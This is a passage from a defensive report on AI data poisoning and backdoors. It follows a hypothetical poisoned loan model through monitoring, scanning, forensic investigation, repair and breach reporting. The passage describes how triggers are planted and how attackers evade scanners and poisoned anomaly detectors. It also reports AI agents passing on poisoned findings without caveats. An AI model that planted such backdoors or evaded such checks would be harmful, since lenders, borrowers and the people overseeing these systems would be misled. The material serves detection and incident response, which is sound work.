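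This works only if the lender's groups match the attack. The table uses the simple detection formula and five extra errors a day throughout. Only the distribution of those errors across the groups changes.

| Where the extra errors fall | Error rate there | All outcomes, including the 90-day wait | Audit of 50 files a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no groups monitored | 5.5% | 144 days | 848 days |
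| Evenly across ten groups, each with 1% of loans | 10% | 157 days | 1,048 days |
| One group with 4% of loans | 17.5% | 93 days | 53 days |
| One group with 1% of loans | 55% | 91 days | 22 days |

The row for ten groups shows what happens if, say, the lender groups its borrowers by postcode but the intruder targeted an occupation. Each group's alarm is then slower than the overall one, although the first of the ten would probably go off somewhat earlier than the table indicates. So the lender should keep monitoring its overall rate too.

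Monitoring more groups adds little delay. If the lender tracked 10,000 overlapping groups, built from combinations of region, occupation and credit history, the threshold would rise from 13.8 to 18.4, so an alarm would need about 19 cases instead of 14. Detection is slower in very narrow groups, because a group that receives one loan a week takes more than three months to produce 14 cases.

Choosing the right features to check is harder than doing the statistics. A lender could plausibly have listed self-employed borrowers in one region with short credit histories, but it would hardly have thought to list borrowers who write their employer's name in an unusual format, the trigger the accomplices planted with clean-label data.

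Monitoring approval rates by group also helps detect wrongful refusals, which never produce a repayment record. Suppose a lender normally approves 50 of a region's 100 daily applicants, and a corrupted model starts refusing 20 of those 50. The region's approval rate immediately drops from 50% to 30%. If the lender monitors 20 such regions under the same false-alarm limit, it needs about 176 applications from the affected region to detect the drop, which takes less than two days. Legitimate retraining or a new lending policy could set off the same alarm, so staff would still have to find out why the rate had changed.

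### Scanning training data and models

Monitoring by group needs decisions to monitor. Scanners can examine training data or a finished model before anyone relies on it.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, screened fine-tuning data for models that summarise documents. They altered some of the example summaries to reverse an article's tone, insert abuse, change a fact or skew how the summary portrayed a demographic group. Standard quality scores stayed normal. To find the altered examples, they fine-tuned a model on the suspect data and estimated how strongly each example had influenced it. The most influential 20% of examples contained 87–89% of the poisoned ones. The top 10% contained only 71–73%, while flagging the top 50% tripled the false alarms.

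They then checked the shortlist for specific signs of tampering, such as a summary that contradicts its article or attaches negative descriptions mainly to one group. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. However, poisoned examples made up at least 2.5% of the data in these tests, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The second stage also finds only the kinds of tampering someone has written a check for. Attackers can plan for such screens. Poisoned data that Hu and colleagues built for simulated control tasks got past both a filter for unusual records and a training method meant to resist bad ones.

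Thota and Nilizadeh also devised a test for people who have the model but not its training data. They made small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measured how often the summaries then left those sentences out. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to the changes as clean ones, and the test separated the two perfectly. When the attacker had tried to evade the test, it still caught 95–98% of poisoned models. The method relies on a quirk of summarising models, so it would not work directly on a loan model or a coding agent.

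Backdoor scanners look for the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft described one it had developed that exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. When a backdoored model is given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, it often repeats pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts candidate phrases from this text and scores them. A phrase ranks highly if the model's attention is concentrated on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and the model's output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

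According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of them on average would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner did less well with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models with such backdoors. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model can't use it, and it doesn't examine an agent's memory.

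When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. It would raise about 11 alarms for every 1,000 models, and about ten of them would be false.

A scanner that depends on memorised phrases may struggle when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and that question would not have triggered it.

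Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a backdoor's trigger from a small model's weights without running the model, which avoids the risk of setting off whatever is hidden in it. This is a partial exception to the warning in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that nobody can find malicious behaviour just by looking at a model's weights. Khilar's method subtracts the weights of the original base model to see what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the scores with those of a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

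The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but correcting for differences in the overall size of the changes eliminated these false alarms. Khilar then simulated an attack by adding the detection score to training as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The method failed on every model trained this way, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The models tested were also far smaller than commercial ones, with at most about half a billion parameters.

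A customer who can only send questions to a model has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answer back to it as the next question, in the hope that the loop would produce the model's trigger. This found triggers in 2.16% of rounds across six models, compared with 0.83% when testers repeated the same prompt, but it found none in one of the six. On clean models, 0.17% of rounds gave a false alarm. If every model behaved like the average and the rounds were independent, a tester would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Over that many rounds, a clean model would have roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm.

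Larger models make most of these checks harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Its teams found that analysing a model's weights is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, but is much less effective on large models. Working backwards to find a trigger was more successful but needed much more computing. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models.

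TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted backdoor. A positive scan therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to detect when the model was about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Researchers had planted the backdoors for the experiments, so the result may not hold against an attacker who expects such a classifier.

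### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's test data. But the model has a backdoor that lets the company get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, in a way only it knows. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

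Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be practically impossible to find by testing. Their construction uses digital signatures, which also protect model files. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether certain details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, which is infeasible without the secret key. In the formula for known-answer tests, s is so close to zero that no practical number of cases would be likely to reveal the backdoor.

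That proof applies to a bank that can only query the model. Someone who could examine the model's internals might spot the added component. For two simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result: no efficient method can find the backdoor, even with the complete weights and training data. Both kinds set part of the model at random instead of learning it. The dishonest trainer follows the correct procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers.

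The proofs assume that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The stronger result applied only to those two kinds of model, though Khilar describes later work that extends such results to image models and some deeper networks. Most importantly for a defender, the proofs assume that the attacker builds the model. An intruder who can only poison the training data needs the model to learn the trigger from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that a trigger too complicated for a defender to recover would also be too complicated for the model to learn.

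These proofs don't rule out finding the corruption in the example, because the lender trains its own model on records that an intruder edited. A lender that buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust can never treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor, but it may still be able to disable one. If the secret lies in the last digits of the requested amount, rounding every amount to the nearest hundred would remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, adding random noise to each input, but they warn that a trainer who expects the noise can design the backdoor to survive it.

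### Asking AI systems to notice

AI agents now find and analyse data for their users. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether three of these agents would notice corrupted data: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). They took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered them to support a false conclusion. For hiring, they added rows from invented studies. They then placed each altered dataset where the agents would find it among genuine ones, and asked the agents to research the subject.

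The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of 450 runs, and in half of all runs they reported the false findings without any caveat. They flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and no combination of agent and prompt did better than 14%. When an agent flagged something, it usually blamed a methodological error rather than deliberate tampering. Prompts that asked for critical analysis did not make the agents reliably better at recognising poisoned data. They reduced the number of false conclusions largely because the agents chose other data or found the poisoned data unsuited to the question.

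Specific instructions worked far better than general ones. When Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to behave like rigorous, sceptical scientists, detection rose to 31%. When they also had the agents carry out a five-part audit of each dataset, it rose to 77%. The agents had to

- look for credible papers that use the dataset
- check its downloads, ratings and other signs of popularity
- calculate simple statistics and look for oddities
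- compare it with other datasets on the same subject
- consider whether someone might have manipulated it.

With the audit, no agent reported a false finding without a caveat, although agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of runs. The audit wrongly advised against using genuine data in three cases (2%). The three agents also missed different things, so treating a dataset as suspect if any of them flagged it raised detection to 96%. That would presumably increase false alarms too.

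Comparing the dataset with others on the same subject gave the strongest indication of poisoning, followed by the simple statistics. A lender can adapt both, for example by having an agent compare the repayment table with the bank's record of payments received. It can't use the checks on papers and popularity, because nobody outside the company has seen the table. The experiments also used public data on disputed social questions, where an agent has less reason to doubt a surprising result than in a field like chemistry.

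### When the monitor learns from bad data

Many monitoring systems are trained models, so an intruder can corrupt them in the same way. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. Each detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when sensor readings differ from it. The researchers added records of attacks to the "normal" training data, which could happen in practice if someone tampered with the plant's archive or merged files carelessly.

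The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The best detector on clean data scored 0.881. It learns to reproduce sequences of normal readings and flags anything it reproduces badly as suspicious. Its score fell to about 0.440 after the researchers added attack records equal to 1% of the normal data, presumably because it had learned to reproduce some of the attacks too.

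| Detector | F1 on clean data | Largest fall in F1 across all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-reproducing neural network (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Comparison with nearby records (LOF) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

A company that chose its detector by its score on clean data would have picked one of the most fragile. Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours did worst, because a few attack records can make similar attacks look normal. The performance of detectors that summarise the data as a whole barely changed. PCA was somewhat less accurate on clean data but much more stable, and it trained in under two seconds.

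The study used a single dataset, and the planted records came from the same set of attacks as the test, which probably made them more effective than an outsider's guesses would be. The setup also favoured the detectors because Ozbek and colleagues set each alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have.

Corrupted data can make even a simple statistical monitor ineffective. The lender's CUSUM alarm compares new errors with a normal rate of 5%, which an analyst calculates from past loans. If the analyst recalculates it after several months of corrupted lending, the normal rate becomes 5.5% and the alarm no longer detects the corruption. The lender can guard against this by keeping a signed copy of the figures from an earlier period and requiring someone to explain any rise before the new rate is adopted.

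## Investigating a compromise and repairing the damage

No official procedure for following up an alarm about a corrupted AI system has been finished. The general US guide to handling break-ins is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists updating the guide as future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to, so it doesn't treat prompt injection or a planted backdoor as the primary cause of an incident.

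The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, offers more detail in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which runs from preparation to the final review. However, its sample playbook for poisoned training data has only two steps, a scan for anomalies and a human review of the results. It includes no method for working out when the data was corrupted or who was affected. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents.

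### Preserving the evidence

When the hypothetical lender's alarm goes off on day 144, its staff don't know whether they are dealing with an attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction, and NIST plans separate guidance for each. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The true share of attacks may be higher, since unrecognised attacks would be missing from the count or listed as malfunctions.

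The lender should preserve the evidence even if it expects an innocent explanation, because copying is cheap and many natural first reactions destroy evidence. Restarting a server erases any change that existed only in its working memory. Deleting a false document removes the proof of what it said. The Coalition for Secure AI itself lists purging an assistant's conversation history as a way to contain an attack, but it recommends making forensic copies first. A sensible order starts with whatever will disappear soonest:

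1. the working memory of the machines that run the model, if someone may have tampered with them
2. logs and stored answers that the system deletes on a schedule, after switching off the deletion
3. system prompts, settings, agents' notes, and the retrieval store with its index
4. the current model's weights, all earlier versions, and the data and code that produced them
5. the record of every decision, with the information the model had at the time.

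Whoever makes each copy should record its fingerprint, the time and their own name, then store the copy where nobody can edit it. Gold expects that linking a compromised model to a particular harm in court will take expert testimony, and an expert will need to show that the files have not changed since the incident. Storage space is rarely an obstacle. A 13-billion-parameter language model takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 24 monthly versions would fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a loan model is far smaller.

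Logs are more often the weak point. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in a talk summary published by NIST (2026). The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the time, user, full prompt and response, model version, documents retrieved and tools called for each request. Investigators need the original response because a language model may answer differently when they repeat the question. The retention period matters as much as the contents. If the lender deleted its decision logs after 90 days, the records of the first 54 days of corrupted lending would be gone by day 144.

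A company that rents its model has to ask the provider to preserve the weights and the provider's own logs. Gold advises checking in advance that contracts require AI vendors to cooperate after an incident.

Investigators may want an AI agent to read all this material, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target forensic tools too. A hidden instruction that misled the insurer's assistant could also mislead an agent that reads the same document as evidence. The agent should therefore work on copies in an isolated environment.

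### Stopping, falling back or adding human review

Brennen says finding the cause can take weeks and recommends that every AI system have a written plan for that period before the system goes into use. The lender's model would make another 420 corrupted approvals if it kept running during a three-week investigation.

Stopping the system prevents further bad decisions and is the safest choice when mistakes are hard to reverse, as with an agent that sends payments. For the lender, it would mean turning away 2,000 applicants a day to avoid 20 bad approvals. A partial stop may be enough. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests disabling an agent's tools or quarantining a suspect data source. An agent that can't make payments, for example, can still answer questions. But a partial stop is possible only if staff know which part to isolate. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident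 Response* (2026) warns that organisations that can't see how an AI system reaches its decisions may suspend far more than necessary.

Falling back to an older version of the model lets the lender keep operating, but nobody yet knows when the tampering began, so the lender has to guess how far back to go. A year-old model is more likely to be clean than last month's, but it was trained on less data about current borrowers. The lender also has to suspend its monthly retraining, or the next model would be trained on the same false records.

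Human review works best when the lender suspects only a small share of the approvals. Checking all 1,000 approvals a day would take 20 times as many reviewers as the lender's audit of 50 files. If the lender suspects only the approvals for one group that receives 4% of the loans, the existing auditors can check all 40 files a day. As in an ordinary audit, they should decide each file without seeing the model's answer. If the lender suspects the wrong group, though, the corrupted approvals will continue elsewhere.

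For this lender, the best choice is probably to use an older model and have people review the suspect group. That would also make it easier to decide whether to cut off the intruder at once or watch for a while, a question Brennen says every response policy should address. Watching may reveal other stolen accounts, and it does much less harm once the corrupted model no longer decides anyone's loan.

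Someone must have the authority to decide quickly whether to take a model offline. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an incident commander is accountable for this step, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise.

### Dating the corruption

The lender can date the corruption by replaying the same applications through its saved models. It might choose 300 past applications from the suspect group and have reviewers agree on the right answers, as in a known-answer test. With 24 monthly versions, it can use a binary search, which halves the range of possible dates with each replay, instead of trying every version.

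Suppose the corruption began with version 20. The lender first replays version 12 and finds it clean, so the corruption must have started later. Version 18 is also clean, but version 21 is corrupted. The lender then finds that version 19 is clean and version 20 is corrupted, so it has identified the first corrupted version in five replays. Five are always enough for 24 versions, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities.

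This works only if the fault persists once it appears. Anthropic's word-selection bug came and went, and an intruder might corrupt a model for two months, restore it, and corrupt it again. If version 12 fell in a clean period between two attacks, the search would wrongly rule out the earlier attack. Replaying all 24 versions avoids this risk. For a loan model that may take only minutes, but if people have to judge each answer, 300 cases would mean 7,200 judgements instead of 1,500.

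Ordinary retraining also changes some decisions, so investigators should look for a sudden jump in one group's approvals rather than any difference. Replaying test cases won't reveal a backdoor unless the cases contain its trigger. Investigators who have already caught a suspicious decision can include the exact input that produced it.

The result is the date of a retraining. The intruder edited the records before then, most likely after the previous retraining. The lender can compare two consecutive copies of its repayment table and look for rows that changed without good reason. The database log should show which account made the edits, and investigators can check what else that account accessed.

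If a system has several parts, staff also need to find out which one caused the errors. For example, if an insurer's assistant gave correct answers in May and wrong ones in June, staff can start from the complete May version and swap in the June model, prompt, documents and memory, one at a time. If a single part is responsible, four replays will identify it. This requires saved copies of all four parts, because the May model alone would not reproduce the May answers.

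### Tracing a bad decision to its training data

If the lender has no earlier copy of the table, it can try to work backwards from the model to the false records. One tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how the model's error on one case would change if a particular training record counted for slightly more. For a test case t and a training record i,

influence = −gₜ · H⁻¹gᵢ.

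Here gᵢ is the gradient for the record, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that record fastest. gₜ is the same for the test case. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply those gradients change as the weights change. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the record would shift the weights.

To trace one bad approval, an investigator treats the approval as the correct answer for the test case. A strongly negative influence then means a training record made the model more confident in approving that applicant. If the records with the most negative influence all belong to self-employed borrowers in one region, the investigator knows which rows to compare with bank statements.

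Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model. Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation that took less than an hour on a single graphics processor for summarisation models with 400 million parameters. They averaged each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, rather than starting from one bad summary. They then ranked the examples by the size of that average, on the theory that poisoned examples need unusually large influence to change a model's behaviour. This ranking was the first stage of the screen described earlier, and 85–92% of the examples that screen flagged were poisoned.

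A defender may have no clean documents to measure against. In that case, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest using the examples with the least influence, which are probably clean. An attacker who knows this could write poison with only moderate influence.

An influence score is an estimate, so the lender should test it by training a model without the flagged records. If the bad approvals disappear, the flagged records probably caused them. If they continue, the lender has either missed some false records or the cause is something else. Removing a few genuine records by mistake does little harm when the table has millions of rows.

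### Finding the people affected

By day 144 the lender has approved 144,000 loans with corrupted models. At five extra defaults for each day of lending, about 720 of those loans will default because of the corruption. The lender knows the outcomes for only the first 54 days of lending, so only about 270 of these defaults have happened so far. The other 450 borrowers have not yet defaulted, and the lender may still be able to offer some of them easier terms.

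The list of defaults doesn't identify the people affected. Ordinary lending would have produced about 7,200 bad loans over the same period, ten times as many as the corruption added, and 70% of the corrupted approvals in the example never default.

The lender can instead train a clean model on corrected records and rerun all 144,000 applications through it. If the clean model rejected 2% of them, staff would have 2,880 files to review. The 2% is an illustration, chosen to match the 20 corrupted approvals a day. At 50 files a day, the review would take 58 working days, and reporting deadlines may pass before it ends.

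Some refusals will happen by chance, because two clean models can disagree about a borderline applicant. If this added another 1%, the number of files to review would grow to 4,320. The lender could train five clean models and review only the files that at least four of them refuse. That would remove many of the borderline cases, along with a few files the compromise did affect. The lender can compare the clean models with each other to see how much disagreement is normal.

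Staff should start with the applicants who most resemble the people in the edited rows. They still have to judge each file themselves, because a clean model makes mistakes too and can't distinguish an accomplice from an honest borrower who received a loan he can't afford.

The lender should also use the clean models to reassess the 144,000 applications it refused in the same period. Corrupted training data may have lowered some applicants' scores as well as raising others', and anyone wrongly refused will never appear in the default figures. If the clean models approve an application, the lender can invite that person to apply again.

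All this requires the information each applicant originally supplied. If the intruder altered the applications too, running them through a clean model will repeat the error, just as checking Michigan's fraud findings against the agency's own incomplete records would have done. The lender would then need an independent source, such as payslips or bank statements.

In some other systems the search is much easier. The insurer can search its retrieval logs for the false document, and a company that has found a backdoor's trigger can search its request logs for that trigger. Without logs, the only safe course may be to contact everyone who used the system while it was compromised.

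### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | A saved version from before the corruption | False records that would corrupt the next retraining |
| Retraining | Corrected data and a clean starting model | The effect of any false records that investigators missed |
| Deleting documents or notes | A list of every altered entry | Copies in indexes, other agents' notes and later models |
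| Unlearning selected examples | The model's weights and a list of the poisoned examples | Part of the corrupted behaviour |
| Further training on clean or safe examples | The model's weights | Possibly the whole backdoor |

Restoring an earlier version is the fastest way to repair a model. If version 20 was the first corrupted one, the lender can return to version 19, which by day 144 is nearly six months old. A model that old may be acceptable for a few weeks while the lender corrects its records and trains a replacement.

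Retraining on corrected data is the most reliable repair if the lender finds all the false records and starts from a clean model. The lender also has to remove anything the corrupted models added to the data, such as the labels they gave to refused applicants. Retraining a loan model is cheap, but retraining a large language model can cost so much that a company will look for a way to fix the existing weights instead.

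Additional training is an alternative, but the evidence that it removes backdoors is poor. Backdoors survived it in experiments by Anthropic, by Boisvert and colleagues, and by Hu, Hu and colleagues. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied weakened only slowly. None of these methods targets the poisoned examples specifically.

Unlearning reduces the influence of chosen training examples without fully retraining the model. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make the answer in each example more likely. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the opposite direction, on the examples they had flagged. This restored an average of 85.3% of the model's original behaviour, using between a sixth and a quarter of the computing resources needed for full retraining. The model's ordinary quality scores fell by less than 0.6%.

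Those quality scores were a poor guide to whether the repair had worked. Besides changing the tone or facts of the summaries, poisoning had made the models copy more sentences from the original article instead of writing their own. The standard score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, barely changed as a result. Unlearning reversed 94–96% of the shift toward copying, but Thota and Nilizadeh could tell only because they measured copying separately. A lender that judged its repair by overall accuracy could miss a failed repair, because overall accuracy hardly changed when the corruption began.

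When attackers designed their poison to evade the method, average recovery fell to between 78% and 82%. Part of the shortfall may come from poisoned examples that nobody flagged, because unlearning can't target them. The experiments also used poison without triggers, so they don't show that unlearning can remove a backdoor.

A partial repair can make the remaining corruption harder to find. Suppose unlearning removed 85.3% of the lender's corruption, leaving about three corrupted approvals a day instead of 20. By the inverse-square rule, detecting the rest would take about 46 times as many cases. That figure is rough, and the lender's model does not write summaries, but any incomplete repair has the same problem. For a lender that can afford to retrain, unlearning makes sense mainly as a temporary measure.

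An organisation that saves enough information during training may be able to rebuild a model without repeating all the work. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this in decentralised learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, several banks might train a shared model to detect fraud. Each bank trains on its own customers' data and sends the others only its changes to the model, so one dishonest bank can poison the model for everyone.

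Retraining from the beginning would require all the honest banks to take part again. Li and colleagues instead replay the stored history without the dishonest participant. At each step, they adjust the honest participants' old updates according to how far the recovered model has moved from the original. These estimates gradually become less accurate, so the honest participants calculate exact updates at intervals and again at the end. In their experiments, the recovered model was comparable to a retrained one and took much less time to produce. The method can't help a group that kept no history or doesn't know which participant was dishonest.

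Deleting a document or an agent's note is simpler, but staff also have to rebuild the search index. The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned memory recommends retraining or resetting the agent if the false notes have affected how it plans.

### Copies outside the repaired system

Replacing a corrupted model with a clean one doesn't correct the answers already given. Some systems keep common answers in a cache, a temporary store, so that they don't have to generate them again. The insurer's assistant could keep giving the wrong flood deadline from such a cache after staff had deleted the false document. Restoring a backup made during the corrupted period could also bring the document back months later.

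The corruption may also have reached other models. Companies often train a small, cheap model on the answers of a larger one, and a model trained this way may have learned the false deadline. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which user inputs enter training data. Companies should also track which of their models' outputs do.

To find these copies, investigators can list everything that read the altered part after the alteration, then everything that read those items, and continue until the list stops growing. In the insurer's case, they would trace the document to the agent's note, then to the agent's conversations, and then to any model fine-tuned on those conversations. They would then need to repair each item on the list separately.

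Records held by other organizations are harder to correct. A lender may have told a credit bureau that a borrower defaulted on a loan the lender should never have made, and other lenders may then have refused that borrower. The lender can ask the bureau to amend the record, but it can't undo the other refusals. In Michigan, clearing a claimant's name did not by itself return the tax refund that the state had taken.

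### Deciding when the incident is over

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with close monitoring and management approval at the main steps. Before service is restored, staff should try to reproduce the original attack on the repaired system. The lender could plant similar false records in a test copy of its table and check that its new controls catch them before the next retraining.

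The lender also has to test the repaired model on applications that played no part in the repair and whose correct answers reviewers have agreed on. Rerunning the 2,880 flagged applications would prove nothing if the lender puts into service the same clean model that flagged them, because it would refuse them all again. If the model wrongly approves none of 300 test applications from the targeted group, the lender can be 95% confident that the model's rate of wrongful approvals in that group is below about 1%.

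The lender can also check the repair against live decisions. If the repair had failed completely, overall defaults would take 108 to 144 days to reveal it, depending on the formula. But the lender now knows which group to watch. In a group with 4% of the loans, an audit sampling two of its files a day needed 53 days to detect the original corruption. Auditing all 40 of the group's daily approvals would detect the same corruption in less than three days, if the auditors recognise the bad loans.

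The Coalition for Secure AI advises holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Staff will still remember what they did, but it will be too early for any repaired loan to have defaulted. The lender could resume normal lending after the audit and hold its review on schedule, but keep the incident open until the outcomes of the first few months of loans are known. Before closing it, the lender should also shut off the intruder's access, deal with every copy on its list and finish reviewing the people affected. It must keep the preserved evidence even longer, since a borrower may dispute a decision, or a second trigger may appear, long after the incident is closed.

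## Who must be told, and when

The lender needs 58 working days to review the loans its corrupted model approved, but the main European deadline for reporting a breach is 72 hours, so it will have to report before it knows which borrowers were harmed. Whether it has to report at all depends on the law. Some laws cover any unauthorised change to personal records, while others apply only if someone obtained or viewed the records.

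### Gold's argument and the European definition

Gold thinks existing breach laws largely miss this kind of incident. He imagines a poisoned credit-scoring model that assesses one demographic group inaccurately. The harm is real, he writes, but nobody has "acquired" a "record" in the sense of California's privacy act, New York's SHIELD Act or Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

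Article 33 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to tell its privacy regulator about a "personal data breach", covers poisoned personal records as well as stolen ones. Article 4(12) defines this as a breach of security leading to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) use the term "integrity breach" for both unauthorised and accidental changes. A named borrower's repayment record is personal data, so an intruder who marks a defaulted loan as repaid causes an integrity breach even if he copies nothing.

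An organisation doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, though it must still record it. The lender's own losses don't count as such a risk, but honest borrowers may have received loans they can't repay, and other applicants may have been wrongly refused. The guidelines count financial loss and discrimination among the possible harms, so the lender should probably notify the regulator. If the risk to individuals is high, Article 34 requires the lender to tell them too, mainly so that they can protect themselves. For example, a borrower who hasn't yet missed a payment could ask for easier terms.

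### When the intruder alters the model

Gold's argument is stronger if the intruder edits the weights of the lender's model but leaves the personal records in the repayment table alone. No single weight describes a borrower. Model inversion can sometimes recover training data, so some weights may hold personal data in a hidden form, and European regulators said in a 2024 opinion that this has to be judged case by case. But the intruder has changed how the model decides, which is different from changing what it has memorised about anyone.

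The argument for notification is stronger for the model's outputs. A named person's credit score is personal data, and Article 4(12) covers a security breach "leading to" the alteration of such data. If the altered model rescores existing customers and overwrites their correct scores, stored personal data has changed because of the intrusion. A new applicant has no earlier score to overwrite, so it is harder to call a wrong first score an alteration.

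The guidelines, a light update of a 2017 text, don't settle this. They say that a breach leaves an organisation unable to ensure compliance with the GDPR's basic principles, including accuracy, and that supports notification. The regulators' newer draft form, the EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), lists 25 kinds of incident, including "unauthorised data modification", but none mentions a model.

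Some corrupted decisions clearly fall outside the definition. The false flood deadline in the insurer's retrieval store is not personal data, even if it misleads many customers. The accomplices who planted a trigger by repaying small loans did not alter any records or break into any system.

In doubtful cases, notifying the regulator is usually safer. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, while failing to report a real breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Gold warns that over-notification can cause public alarm and lawsuits, but that is a stronger reason to hesitate before writing to every customer than before notifying a regulator.

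### American rules

Gold's argument is stronger for the United States. He explains that state breach laws generally apply when someone acquires particular kinds of personal information without authorisation, such as Social Security numbers or financial account credentials. An intruder who only edits a column of repayment dates may not acquire any of this information.

New York's SHIELD Act, passed in 2019, covers unauthorised access to data as well as acquisition. An intruder usually has to open a table to edit it. If the table also holds account numbers, the edit could therefore be reportable in New York, but not in a state whose law covers only acquisition. The lender's intruder had also copied the customer table days earlier. If investigators find a record of that copying in the logs, the lender will probably have to notify people in both kinds of state, whatever happened to its model.

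Two federal rules have broader definitions because they protect investors and the banking system. As adopted in 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for publicly traded companies covered unauthorised events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. A company had four business days to disclose such an event after deciding that it was material (important to investors), and could not unreasonably delay that decision. An unauthorised change to a model would count even if the model held no personal data. But 720 extra defaults might be material for a small lender but not for a large bank.

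US bank regulators adopted a rule in 2021 that also covers harm to data integrity. It gave a bank 36 hours to tell its regulator after determining that an incident had seriously disrupted its business or was reasonably likely to. Twenty bad approvals among 1,000 a day might never meet that threshold. Companies should check both rules for later amendments.

### The EU AI Act

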